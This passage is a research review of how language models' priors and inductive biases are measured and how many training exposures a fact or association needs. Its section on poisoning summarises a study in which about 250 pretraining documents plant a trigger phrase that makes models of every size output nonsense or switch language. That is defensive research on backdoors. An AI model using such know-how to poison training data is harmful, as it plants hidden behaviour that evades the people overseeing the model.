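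Zhu and Griffiths asked GPT-4 about six everyday quantities, including lifespans, film earnings and baking times for cakes. Its most common final answers matched those that earlier experimenters had got from people. Zhu and Griffiths had to compare the distributions by eye because the human results were available only as graphs. The distributions differed most for the reigns of pharaohs, which people overestimate because they assume modern lifespans. GPT-4's answers were more realistic. GPT-4 is now an old model, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

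They also checked whether a recovered prior could predict GPT-4's other answers, using questions about how strongly a protein affects a gene. The results support the method only modestly. When the protein could switch the gene on, predictions based on the recovered prior had a correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4's answers, compared with 0.85 for a prior that treated all strengths as equally likely. When the protein could switch the gene off, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, but the recovered prior's typical error was slightly larger.

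Zhu and Griffiths then applied the method to events that nobody can check yet. They gave GPT-4 a year for the arrival of human-level AI and asked when superhuman AI would follow. For each later round, they drew a new year for human-level AI at random between 2024 and GPT-4's previous answer. The median final answer was 2042.

This figure represents GPT-4's prior only if its answers rest on the experimenters' assumption that human-level AI is equally likely to arrive in any year of that range. A model that added nine and a half years to every date it was given would also end with a median of about 2042, because each draw moves the date back towards 2024 and each answer moves it forward again. The result could therefore come from adding about a decade each time, combined with the experimenters' choice of 2024 as the earliest year.

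### When the chain doesn't settle on the prior

In another experiment, Zhu and Griffiths gave GPT-4 the results of ten coin tosses and asked how many heads to expect in 100 more. They used each answer to generate the next ten tosses. The final answers clustered near 0 and 100. Interpreted as a prior, this would mean that GPT-4 expected most coins to land almost always heads or almost always tails.

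Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, offer a simpler explanation. Suppose a model repeats the proportion it sees, so that three heads in ten tosses lead it to predict 30 in 100. If the next ten tosses are drawn at that rate, the number of heads will vary by chance around three. Eventually a set of ten comes up all heads or all tails, and from then on the model's prediction never changes. The average proportion across chains stays at 30%, so 30% of the chains that start with three heads end at all heads and the rest end at all tails. The answers form the same U shape without any prior about coins.

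Cui and Yu propose repeating the experiment from different starting values. A model that samples from its posterior will end with the same distribution each time, while one that copies the proportion won't. They tried this on six models:

| Model | Did the result depend on the start? | Where the coin answers ended |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Yes | All heads or all tails, in the proportions expected from copying |
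| GPT-4o | No | Nearly always all heads |
| Gemma 2 2B | Little | Mostly all tails |
| Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | Around 50% heads |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | Mostly low shares of heads |

GPT-4o's chains ended at all heads because it avoided predicting zero heads, which left all heads as the only state where a chain could get stuck. Cui and Yu attribute this to the repeated prompting, not to a prior that coins always land heads. They didn't test the original GPT-4, so copying is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation of that model's U shape.

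Their test can rule out that a model is sampling from its posterior, but can't confirm it. GPT-4o passed, and so would the coin learner that always names the more probable type. On the lifespan question, all six models ended with similar answers from every start. A model that always gave the typical lifespan for a man of the stated age would too, but its answers would hardly ever include an early death, even if early deaths were common in its prior.

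A language model may also not have a single prior to recover. If it does, its prediction should stay the same on average when it learns from its own guesses. In the coin example, the learner's initial probability of a head is 0.74. It rises to about 0.88 after a head and falls to about 0.35 after a tail. The average of these two, weighted by the learner's initial probabilities of a head and a tail, is again 0.74. Statisticians call this the martingale property. According to *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), a model whose predictions satisfy it behaves as if it had coherent beliefs about some hidden variable, which it updates as data arrive.

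Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that language models often started with biased expectations about coins but then updated them broadly in line with Bayes' theorem. However, *Position* (2026), a paper on coordinating AI agents, cites a 2024 experiment in which language models violated the martingale property, a condition of Bayesian updating. It suggests that differences in pretraining data and prompts may explain the mixed results. A prior recovered with one prompt may therefore not predict the model's behavior with another.

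### Scoring guesses about curves

*In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* infers a model's prior from its numerical guesses. The researchers showed a model up to 49 pairs of numbers from an unknown function and asked for the output at a new input. They compared its guess with the predictions of several Gaussian processes.

A Gaussian process is a prior over curves. Once it has some points on a curve, it predicts the height at any other input as a bell curve, with a centre and a variance. Its kernel is a formula for how closely the heights at two inputs are related, given the distance between them. The researchers mainly compared the squared exponential kernel, which produces very smooth curves, with the Matérn ½ kernel, which produces jagged ones like a chart of share prices. If the output variance and the length scale are both 1, the formulas are

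squared exponential: exp(−distance² / 2)

Matérn ½: exp(−distance)

The curve's heights at two inputs 0.1 apart have a correlation of 0.995 under the squared exponential kernel and 0.905 under Matérn ½. Increasing the length scale stretches the curve sideways, so it changes more slowly.

The score of a guess under each kernel is the logarithm of the probability density that the kernel's bell curve gives it:

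score = −½ log(2πv) − (guess − centre)² / 2v

Here v is the variance of the bell curve. The researchers averaged this score over many guesses and took the kernel with the highest average as an approximation of the model's inductive bias. They also recorded how far each guess was from the true output, which shows whether the model was learning the function at all.

The main experiments used three Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion weights. Their errors were generally close to those of a Gaussian process with the correct kernel, and well below those expected from copying the output of the nearest input. Other model families did worse. Among the Llama models, only the one with 70 billion weights beat the copying rule, and it did so only occasionally. The Mistral models did very badly.

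For functions of one input, the guesses of all three Qwen models scored highest under Matérn ½ and lowest under the squared exponential, even when the true function was smooth. The Gemma and Llama models showed the same pattern, but people seem to expect smooth functions. With two inputs, the Qwen models' guesses scored highest under a moderately rough kernel, and with three or four inputs, they scored highest under the smoothest kernel.

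### Why rough kernels score too well

The researchers warn that the scoring favours rough kernels. A rough curve can change a lot between two known points, so the kernel gives a wide bell curve that tolerates errors. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.1 under a smooth kernel and 0.3 under a rough one, with the same centre:

| Distance of the guess from the centre | Score, smooth kernel | Score, rough kernel | Ratio of the densities |
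|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.38 | 0.29 | 3 to 1 for smooth |
| 0.3 | −3.12 | −0.21 | 18 to 1 for rough |
| 0.6 | −16.6 | −1.7 | About 3 million to 1 for rough |

A perfect guess favours the smooth kernel by only 3 to 1, while a few bad guesses can favour the rough one by millions to one. So a model whose prior favours smooth curves will appear to have a prior that favours rough ones if it makes occasional arithmetic mistakes.

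To check for this, the researchers scored the guesses of Gaussian processes whose kernels they knew. Guesses from a squared exponential process about squared exponential functions still scored much higher under Matérn ½, so the method failed to recover a known bias. To reduce the rough kernels' advantage, they then estimated extra variance from the size of the errors and added the same amount to every kernel's predictions. After this correction, the language models' guesses scored higher under smoother kernels for some functions. The models still favoured short length scales, meaning curves that change quickly. This is better evidence of a bias towards unpredictable functions than the original ranking of kernels.

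The apparent preference for smoothness with three or four inputs may also come from the scoring. The true functions had an output variance of 0.001, but the Gaussian processes used for scoring assumed a variance of 1. With several inputs, the examples are far apart and the Gaussian processes' bell curves stay wide, so almost any sensible guess falls near the centre and the narrowest curve gets the best score. The scores with four inputs were practically identical for smooth and rough functions, which suggests that the models' guesses had little effect on the scores.

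### Training a model to expect smoother functions

The researchers also tried to change the bias, using a form of LoRA to train Qwen models on smooth functions of one input. They used either supervised training on the correct outputs or reinforcement learning with higher rewards for closer guesses. The table gives the average scores under the smooth kernel after 2,000 steps of training, where values nearer zero are better:

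| Model and test functions | Before training | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, smooth | −6,390 | −3,830 | −3,990 |
| 8B, rough | −5,030 | −5,980 | −3,780 |
| 14B, smooth | −3,500 | −3,690 | −3,320 |
| 14B, rough | −3,310 | −5,750 | −3,220 |

Supervised training and reinforcement learning both moved the 8B model's guesses about smooth functions much closer to the smooth kernel's predictions. On rough functions, reinforcement learning still helped, but supervised training had the opposite effect. The researchers take this as a sign that supervised training overfits to the kind of function used in training, and that reinforcement learning generalises better. The 14B model changed much less on smooth functions, and supervised training made its score slightly worse.

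Both kinds of training also reduced the 8B model's errors. More accurate guesses tend to score better under every kernel, so a better score doesn't necessarily mean that the model's expectations about smoothness have changed. The researchers explain Llama 3.1 8B's improvement under all the kernels this way. They think the explanation applies less to Qwen3, which was already fairly accurate.

### The inductive bias probe

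In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test whether a model's inductive bias fits a given description of the world, which they call a world model. A world model assigns each input to a state, which contains everything that matters for the task. In the board game Othello, for instance, the input is a list of moves and the state is the resulting board position. Different lists of moves can lead to the same position.

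The probe fine-tunes fresh copies of a pretrained model on many small data sets. In the simplest version, each data set labels every state 0 or 1 at random, so that inputs in the same state always share a label. The researchers then collect each copy's predictions for new inputs. They can't mark these as right or wrong, because a small data set leaves the labels of many states open. Instead, they compare pairs of inputs:

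R-IB = probability that two inputs in the same state get the same prediction

D-IB = probability that two inputs in different states get different predictions

R-IB stands for inductive bias towards respecting state, and D-IB for inductive bias towards distinguishing state. Both are averages over all the data sets.

For a small example, take a counter on a track with two squares. It starts on square 1 and can stay, move right or move left. The sequences "stay" (A) and "right, left" (B) end on square 1, while "right" (C) and "stay, right" (D) end on square 2. Each learner trains on A and D only, and we then collect its predictions for all four sequences. (The real probe scores only new inputs.) There are four equally likely ways to label the two squares:

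| Learner | Squares labelled 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the square | 0000 | 0011 | 1100 | 1111 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Follows the number of moves | 0000 | 0101 | 1010 | 1111 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Always answers 0 | 0000 | 0000 | 0000 | 0000 | 1 | 0 |
| Guesses at random | Varies | Varies | Varies | Varies | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each group of four digits gives the predictions for A, B, C and D. The learner that counts moves fits both training examples, but it treats A like C and B like D. R-IB compares A with B and C with D, and the learner's predictions agree in half of the cases. D-IB compares the four pairs from different squares. The learner's predictions never differ for A and C or for B and D, and they differ half the time for A and D and for B and C, so the average is 0.25.

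The perfect learner gets a D-IB of 0.5, because two squares get the same label half the time by chance. The learner that always answers 0 has a perfect R-IB, and the random guesser has the same D-IB as the perfect learner, so neither score alone distinguishes the perfect learner from both of the others. Vafa and colleagues rescale their published scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

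### Tracks and Othello boards

Vafa and colleagues first applied the probe to small networks they trained for the purpose. Some learned to predict moves on a track with up to five squares, and others to predict moves in Othello. On the five-square track, every network's top prediction was always a legal move, and in Othello it was legal more than 99% of the time.

For each network, the researchers used 100 data sets of 100 examples each. They also fine-tuned networks with random weights to see what pretraining had added. The LSTM in the table is an older kind of network that reads a sequence one step at a time, and Mamba-2 is a state-space model.

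| Task and network | R-IB, random weights | R-IB, pretrained | D-IB, random weights | D-IB, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-square track, transformer | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Five-square track, LSTM | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Othello, transformer | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Othello, Mamba-2 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.69 |

Scores were higher on tracks with fewer squares. The transformer did worse on the track than the other kinds of network, and pretraining didn't raise either of its scores on Othello. A network can therefore predict legal moves almost perfectly and still give different answers for two lists of moves that lead to the same position.

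Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group inputs by which moves are legal next, since that is what pretraining rewarded. The three middle squares of the five-square track all allow the same moves, and different Othello boards can have the same legal moves too. The pretrained Othello transformer had a D-IB of 0.46 for such boards, compared with 0.63 for boards with different legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to reproduce the board, the boards they produced often contained errors but still implied the correct legal moves.

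They also claim that networks with better probe scores learn new tasks better, but their numbers don't support this. They fine-tuned ten networks (five pretrained and five with random weights) to answer three questions about the Othello board, such as which colour has more pieces. They then correlated accuracy with R-IB / (1 − D-IB), which is higher for better probe scores. The paper gives correlations of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 for the three questions, without their signs. Recalculated from the published scores, the correlations have the same sizes but are all negative, because the networks with random weights tend to have higher ratios and lower accuracy. For example, pretraining raised the transformer's accuracy on the colour question from 75% to 96%, while its ratio fell from about 4.5 to 1.9. The networks learned something useful in pretraining that these scores don't measure.

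### Planetary orbits and a false law of gravity

The best-known experiment in the paper tests whether a network that predicts orbits has learned Newton's laws. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens. It predicted the planets' next positions very accurately, with a one-step mean squared error about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that assumes each planet stays where it is.

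Under Newton's laws, the state consists of the planets' masses and their positions and velocities relative to the sun. The researchers made 100 small data sets in which the output was a simple function of this state, and fine-tuned a copy of the transformer on each. Because the outputs were continuous, they measured how close two predictions were instead of whether they matched. The transformer often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

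They then fine-tuned it to predict the force of gravity on each planet. When they provided 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, its predictions for the rest were poor. In a larger test, they trained it on the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They then used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law that its predictions implied. Newton's law is

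F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The search gave a different formula for each of five samples of predictions, including these two:

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

Under the first of these, gravity wouldn't depend on distance. The researchers ran the same search on predictions from a simple method that knew the true state and averaged the two most similar training examples. The search recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so it was able to find the right formula.

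One possible objection is that positions don't reveal everything the force depends on. A light planet and a heavy one follow practically the same orbit around a much heavier sun, but the force on the heavy one is greater. In the larger test, the researchers therefore included two true forces from each test system in the training data. The masses don't change within a system, so the transformer then only had to learn the effect of distance. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose movements reveal more about the masses. The results were just as poor, and the search gave F ∝ m₁ / exp(r).

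Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it used different laws for different samples. The formulas are weaker evidence for this than they look. All five samples came from the same fine-tuned transformer, and a search for formulas can give very different results when the predictions are inaccurate and no simple law fits them. The experiment shows that the transformer didn't apply Newton's law to the new task, but it doesn't show that the transformer contained five other laws.

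### A small test of general language models

The track, Othello and orbit networks were each trained on only one kind of data, whereas the training text of general language models covers gravity. Vafa and colleagues therefore tried a smaller experiment on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They couldn't fine-tune these models, so they put the examples in the prompt. Each prompt listed 450 positions of a planet around its sun, with the size of the force at ten of them, and the model had to predict it at the other 440. The prompts labelled the force values "outcomes" and didn't mention force.

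Most of the predictions were poor, and symbolic regression again failed to produce Newton's law. This is limited evidence about the models' biases, because there were only five solar systems and the researchers didn't run the full probe. A model also had to write out 450 numbers, so it could recognise the law and still miscalculate. A prompt that named the force would have helped to show whether a model had failed to recognise the law or had made mistakes in applying it. All three models date from 2025, so the results may not hold for the leading models of 2026.

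### Was the failure due to how the network saw the positions?

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute much of the orbit result to how Vafa and colleagues encoded positions. Vafa's team divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own token. At the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring intervals are no more alike than those for distant ones, so the network has to learn from data which positions are close together.

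Liu and colleagues took the trained network that Vafa and colleagues had released and tried to read each coordinate from its tokens with a linear formula. The formula explained about 86% of the variation, but small circles came out as blurred clouds. Without accurate positions, the network can't calculate distances or forces. In their simpler experiment with waves, doubling the number of intervals required a little more than twice as much data to keep the map equally accurate.

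Liu and colleagues then built networks that took the coordinates directly as numbers. Small errors quickly accumulated, and the predicted planets fell into the sun or left the system. Adding random noise to the earlier positions during training made the networks more robust, and they predicted orbits better than networks that took the coordinates as tokens. Vafa and colleagues had also tried direct coordinates and found that tokens worked better, but Liu and colleagues got that result only when they left out the noise.

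Even so, the networks didn't automatically represent forces. What they represented depended on how many earlier positions they could see:

| Positions visible | Variation in force explained | Variation in the shape of the orbit explained |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 99.9% | About 90% |
| 100 | About 90% | About 99.8% |

Liu and colleagues call the network with two positions Newtonian and the one with 100 Keplerian, after the astronomer who described orbits as ellipses. With 100 positions, a network can fit an ellipse and continue along it. This gave more accurate long-range predictions, because it is less sensitive to noise. With two positions, it has to rely on something close to Newton's rule for short steps:

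next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The acceleration is the force divided by the planet's mass, so a network given two positions needs the force, or something equivalent, to predict the next position well. It therefore isn't surprising that the researchers could read the force from the network's internal activity. Their data were also simpler, with one planet per system and a sun that always had the same mass, so the force depended only on the planet's position.

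*Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026) trains networks to output forces, energy and angular momentum while they learn to predict orbits. Because the labels supply the physics, this doesn't test whether prediction alone leads a network to Newton's laws.

Liu and colleagues show that the encoding and the number of visible positions strongly affect what a network represents, but they didn't run the inductive bias probe. Vafa and colleagues had already argued that reading a quantity from a network's activity doesn't show that the network will use it on a new task. Fine-tuning the two-position network on a few examples of a new task that depends on force would test whether it extrapolates according to Newton's law.

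## How many exposures a fact or a trigger phrase takes

A model's existing biases also affect how many times something must appear in training before the model's answers change. This is hard to measure with ordinary training data, because nobody can count exactly how often a given fact appears in hundreds of billions of words. Researchers therefore write texts that exist nowhere else, insert them into the training data a known number of times, and test the model afterwards.

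Each exposure changes the weights, and training on other text between exposures can undo part of that change. The spacing and wording of the exposures may therefore matter as well as their number.

### How a single surprising text spreads

Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, inserted one text at a time into a model's training data. They used a language model to write 1,320 short texts around 12 keywords, three each for colours, places, jobs and foods. The 110 texts for each keyword ranged from facts through fantastical stories and false claims to scrambled words. One text ended by linking joy to the colour vermilion. After training on it, a model also gave vermilion as the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin. The researchers call this spread into unrelated answers priming.

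Each text had its own training run. It took one of the eight places in every batch for 20 to 40 batches in a row, while the rest of the batch came from ordinary instructions or Wikipedia. The researchers then compared the probability of the keyword before and after training:

memorisation score = P_after(keyword | the text's own opening) / P_before(keyword | the text's own opening)

priming score = average of P_after(keyword | test phrase) / P_before(keyword | test phrase)

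The test phrases share the keyword's theme but are otherwise unrelated to the text, such as a prompt for the colour of sand. Suppose training raises the probability of "vermilion" after the text's own opening from 0.0001 to 0.5, giving a memorisation score of 5,000. If the probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.002 after a phrase about sand, and from 0.00002 to 0.001 after one about water, the ratios are 200 and 50, and the priming score is their average, 125. The model would still call sand vermilion only once in 500 answers, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean frequent mistakes. But the researchers also sampled answers from a trained model and found that the keyword appeared more often.

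The best predictor of priming, out of eight measurements taken of each text before training, was the probability that the model gave the keyword in its context. The other measurements included the text's length, its readability and the model's overall error on it. Texts whose keyword had a probability below about 0.001 spread into unrelated answers, while texts above that level hardly did. The pattern held for PaLM-2, Gemma and Llama models. Dividing by small numbers doesn't explain it, because all 110 texts for a keyword share the same test phrases, so their priming scores are divided by the same starting probabilities.

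In one series of runs, a text appeared only once every 20 batches, and the link between surprise and priming was already clear after three exposures. The link held at intervals from 1 to 50 batches. Each time the text appeared, it made up an eighth of the batch. Pretraining batches often hold hundreds or thousands of sequences, so the same text would have much less influence on each update. The link is also a pattern across many texts, and some of them may have caused very little priming after three exposures.

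### Do larger updates explain the link with surprise?

Training may have to raise the probability of a surprising keyword from 0.00001 to nearly 1, but that of an expected keyword only from 0.1. Memorising the surprising text might therefore take a larger change in the weights, which then affects other answers.

The first update can't explain this. Under the usual training objective, the push on the correct word's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the word's current probability. That factor is 0.9 when p is 0.1, 0.999 when p is 0.001 and 0.99999 when p is 0.00001, so the push barely changes around the threshold. But an improbable word keeps getting almost the full push for more steps, so the total change could still be larger.

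If this were the explanation, priming should grow along with memorisation. Sun and colleagues found that the two rose together over the first five updates in PaLM-2 but not in Llama or Gemma, although surprise predicted priming in all three. A version of PaLM-2 with additional instruction training also differed significantly from the original, so the architecture alone doesn't determine how closely the two are linked. Larger updates may partly explain priming in one model, but the researchers say they still don't know the mechanism.

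The researchers got more direct evidence by making the keyword less surprising. Their "stepping-stone" method rewrites a text so that related words lead up to the keyword. For example, a text claiming that ripe bananas are vermilion is rewritten to describe them first as bright red-orange. They applied the method to the four texts per keyword that had caused the most priming. The median priming score fell by 75% in PaLM-2 and by about 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still memorised the original texts. Texts chosen for extreme scores tend to score lower when retested, but simply rewriting the texts or adding consequences reduced priming less than the stepping stones did. The stepping stones also changed the texts in other ways, so the test doesn't completely isolate the effect of the keyword's probability.

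The other method changes the weight update instead of the text. After training, the researchers cancelled the largest 8% of the weight changes. Median priming fell by 96% in PaLM-2, about 70% in Gemma and about 50% in Llama, while memorisation stayed largely intact. In PaLM-2, cancelling only the largest 4% had a mild effect. Keeping only the largest 15% preserved both memorisation and priming. Either the largest changes or the rest are therefore enough to preserve memorisation, but priming depends much more on the largest ones, and nobody has explained why.

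### A trigger phrase and 250 documents

In priming, a model applies an association too widely, whereas Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied an association that applies only after a specific trigger phrase. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on data that included 100, 250 or 500 scattered documents linking the trigger to nonsense.

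With 250 documents, but not with 100, models of every size learned to produce nonsense after the trigger and ordinary text otherwise. The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to a model, expressed roughly as the number of equally likely tokens it would be choosing among. The trigger raised perplexity by more than 200, and a rise of 50 already makes text noticeably worse.

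The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on over 20 times as much ordinary text. The models also learned the association at about the same point in training, after processing similar numbers of these documents. The number of documents therefore mattered more than their share of the data.

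In this comparison, larger models had more data, as is usual in pretraining. Larger models also tend to need fewer examples, which could have hidden an effect of dilution. Souly and colleagues partly addressed this by training the 600-million-parameter and 2-billion-parameter models on half and double the standard amount of data, with similar results. They also continued training a single 6.9-billion-parameter model, using documents that linked a trigger to a switch from English to German. They varied the share of these documents from 0.1% to 5%, and the model's success again depended mainly on how many it had seen. However, these runs lasted only 300 steps, so they can't show what dilution does over a full pretraining run.

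The model needed more trigger documents in total when many of them were in the same batch. Souly and colleagues hypothesize that this is because the model needs a certain number of successive updates on the association, and documents that share a batch contribute to only one update. When they trained the model for at least 1,700 more steps on ordinary text, the association slowly weakened.

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) found in *Hubble* that dilution does matter for other material. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, and inserted book passages, biographies and test questions up to 256 times each. Models memorised a text better when the whole data set was smaller, even with the same number of exposures. Because they chose the texts and counts at random, this is strong evidence that dilution caused the difference.

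The two results are compatible because the models had different things to learn. All of Souly's documents taught one response to one phrase, whereas Wei's models had to remember the content of each text. Souly also mainly measured whether the trigger worked well enough to ruin the output, which may hide moderate differences in how strongly a model had learned the association. Neither team inserted the other's kind of text, so these explanations are untested.

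### How often an ordinary fact has to recur

In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) invented 2,048 facts, such as that Arqous is a spice made from celery stalks. For each fact they produced 200 to 300 documents in different styles, averaging about 20 tokens each. They inserted the facts at different rates into the pretraining data of models with 360 million weights, then tested the models with four-option multiple-choice questions.

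In English, accuracy rose from 34% without any exposures to about 96%. The rise was steep up to about 300 exposures and levelled off near 1,000. The researchers describe the curve as roughly logarithmic:

accuracy = a × log(exposures + 1) + b

If the curve followed this formula exactly between 34% at zero and 96% at 1,000, accuracy would be about 61% after 20 exposures, 75% after 100 and 85% after 300. The first 20 exposures would add 27 points, while the last 900 would add 21. There is therefore no single number of exposures at which a model learns a fact. A stricter test would require more exposures for the same accuracy, because producing the answer "celery stalks" unprompted is harder than picking it from four options.

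An exposure to a fact also helps much less when it is in a different language from the question. When Gaber and colleagues trained models on both English and Arabic, one exposure in the other language was worth only 0.9% of one in the question's language. In a model with 7 billion weights, the figure rose to just 5.9%. They also trained a model on two copies of English that had identical grammar and meanings but used different token numbers for the same words, and the facts still didn't transfer between them. So a thousand statements of a fact may contribute almost nothing to an answer if the model has not connected their tokens with those of the question.

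In natural data, researchers have to estimate how many times a model has seen a fact. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found a linear relationship between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability that a model recalls it correctly, and this relationship appeared early in training. Gaber and colleagues note that such studies usually find slower learning than controlled experiments do. One possible reason is that the counts include texts that mention a person or company without stating the fact. Frequent facts also tend to appear in more varied contexts, so the correlation can't separate the effect of repetition from the effect of variety.

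### Forgetting between exposures

A model may answer a question correctly at one point in training and get it wrong later. *LMEnt* (2025) observed models both learning and forgetting facts throughout pretraining. For this reason, *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) measures recall as a function of the number of encounters instead of looking for a single moment when a model acquires a fact.

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed the pretraining of OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights and inserted passages about invented people, places and events. Some passages appeared once, and others appeared ten times at intervals of 100 steps, either word for word or in paraphrase. They tracked the probability of the correct answer step by step. Each exposure raised it immediately, and the gain then shrank until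 the next exposure. The larger model gained more per exposure, but earlier training on more text did not increase the gain.

Forgetting was fast at first and then slowed down. The share of the gain that a model lost between two times depended on the ratio of those times:

share lost ≈ a × log(later time / earlier time)

A model would therefore lose as much between steps 10 and 100 after the last exposure as between steps 100 and 1,000. The constant a is the rate of forgetting. If each gain disappears completely before the next exposure, the gains can never add up, however long training continues. Chang and colleagues use the term "learnability threshold" for the longest interval between exposures that still allows learning, and propose it as a reason why models fail to learn rare facts. They estimated this threshold by extrapolating the forgetting curves and did not test it by increasing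 the gap between exposures. With batches one-sixteenth of the original size, each exposure had a larger immediate effect, but the estimated threshold was dozens of times shorter.

When a text appears during pretraining also matters. Wei and colleagues inserted texts at different phases and found that a model can forget early ones if they aren't repeated. So although spreading exposures over separate batches gives a model more updates, the model can forget the text between exposures if the gaps are very long.

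### When paraphrases help

Paraphrases could help a model separate a fact from the wording of one sentence. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li, rewording raised the recall of invented biographies from 9.7% to 96.6%. Chang and colleagues found a much weaker effect. Verbatim repetition produced larger gains at first, but models usually forgot the repeated texts faster, so repetition and paraphrasing ended at a similar level. In the latest model they tested, however, the rate of forgetting on reworded questions was 0.21 for both, and paraphrasing did slightly worse on questions that combined several facts.

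Lee and colleagues attribute the disagreement to batch size. They trained OLMo-2 models on scientific papers, court opinions and medical cases that the models had not seen before. With batches of 64, repeating the original text helped for about 20 exposures, after which performance fell sharply. Alternating it with nine paraphrases extended the improvement to about 40 exposures. Paraphrasing helped only models with at least 7 billion weights and slightly harmed the smallest one. With batches of 256, the advantage of paraphrasing largely disappeared, probably because the additional ordinary text in each batch also prevents overfitting.

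Chang's batches contained 2,048 sequences and Allen-Zhu and Li's contained only 96, so the explanation fits both results. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the two experiments also used different models and material, and Lee and colleagues tested small batches with only six documents.

Texts that explain the same content in another way helped more than paraphrases. Lee and colleagues generated textbook chapters, blog posts and question-and-answer pages from each document, and kept the total number of tokens equal across conditions. The table gives the results for a model with 7 billion weights after 100 steps, with batches of 1,024 as in ordinary pretraining:

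| Training text | Stated facts, multiple choice | Inferences, multiple choice | Log probability of the stated answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 34.3% | 41.3% | −16.30 |
| Original, repeated | 37.2% | 42.1% | −10.00 |
| Original and paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% | −10.33 |
| Original, paraphrases and explanations | 40.3% | 49.2% | −9.56 |
| Explanations only | 42.3% | 50.9% | −11.99 |

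The inference results come from 322 questions, so differences of a point or less mean very little. Still, the explanations improved accuracy on both kinds of multiple-choice question, even though they contained the exact target phrases less often than the original did. Repetition made those phrases far more probable but raised accuracy on stated facts by only three points. A count of exposures is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test was used to measure learning.

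In fine-tuning, a few rewordings of a fact may be enough. *Knowledge-Instruct* (2025) trained a Llama model on up to five paraphrases of each fact about a set of companies, and accuracy began to level off at about three. Each new paraphrase also seems to have added an exposure, so the benefit may come partly from repetition. Even with rewording, a model can learn a fact in one direction and fail when asked for it in reverse, as the next section explains.

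### Why a trigger can be cheaper to learn than a fact

The published numbers don't prove that a trigger takes less data to learn than a fact. Souly's models needed between 100 and 250 documents to learn a trigger, while Gaber's much smaller model had learned most of its facts after about 300 exposures. The trigger took far more tokens, about 420,000 compared with roughly 6,000 for 300 short statements of one fact. Its advantage is that the number of documents needed stayed nearly constant as the amount of ordinary text grew.

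The odds formula suggests one reason. Documents without the trigger phrase fit both the rule "always write normally" and the rule "write nonsense after this phrase and normally otherwise", so only documents with the phrase count as evidence. If the trigger were a common expression, ordinary documents would contain it too, and each of those would be evidence against the nonsense rule. The models that learned to switch to German rarely did so after similar-looking phrases, which confirms that they had learned a precise cue.

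But a name like Arqous is just as distinctive and just as absent from ordinary text, so by the same reasoning dilution shouldn't affect facts about invented things. Wei's results show that it does affect inserted texts, and both teams found that models forgot some of what they had learned when training continued. Forgetting must therefore matter too, and the formula omits it. Gaber and colleagues repeated their experiment with common human names, but accuracy was already 60% before any exposure and levelled off at about 87%. They suspect that the names of real people or the quality of the questions affected these scores, so we can't tell whether common names slow learning.

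What the model has to produce may matter more than the cue. Any nonsense will do after the trigger, so the model only has to learn when to start writing it. To learn which of 1,000 possible products belongs to an invented company, it needs about ten bits of new information for each company. All the trigger documents also strengthen the same association, while separate facts may interfere with one another. A document full of nonsense gives the model many large errors to correct, whereas only a few words in a short statement carry the fact. These explanations are all plausible, but none of the experiments tested them separately.

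A crossed design like the one Garcia and Koelling used with rats could show whether a trigger phrase takes few exposures to learn because the phrase is rare or because the response is nonsense. It would pair either a rare or a common phrase with either nonsense or a specific fact, using documents of the same length and the same models. If a rare phrase reduced the number of exposures equally for both responses, the cue would be responsible. If nonsense took fewer exposures after both phrases, the response would be responsible. If a rare phrase helped only with nonsense, the result would be the closest parallel to that of the rats, which readily linked taste to illness but not to shock.

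## What is learned from a prompt but not from training on the same text

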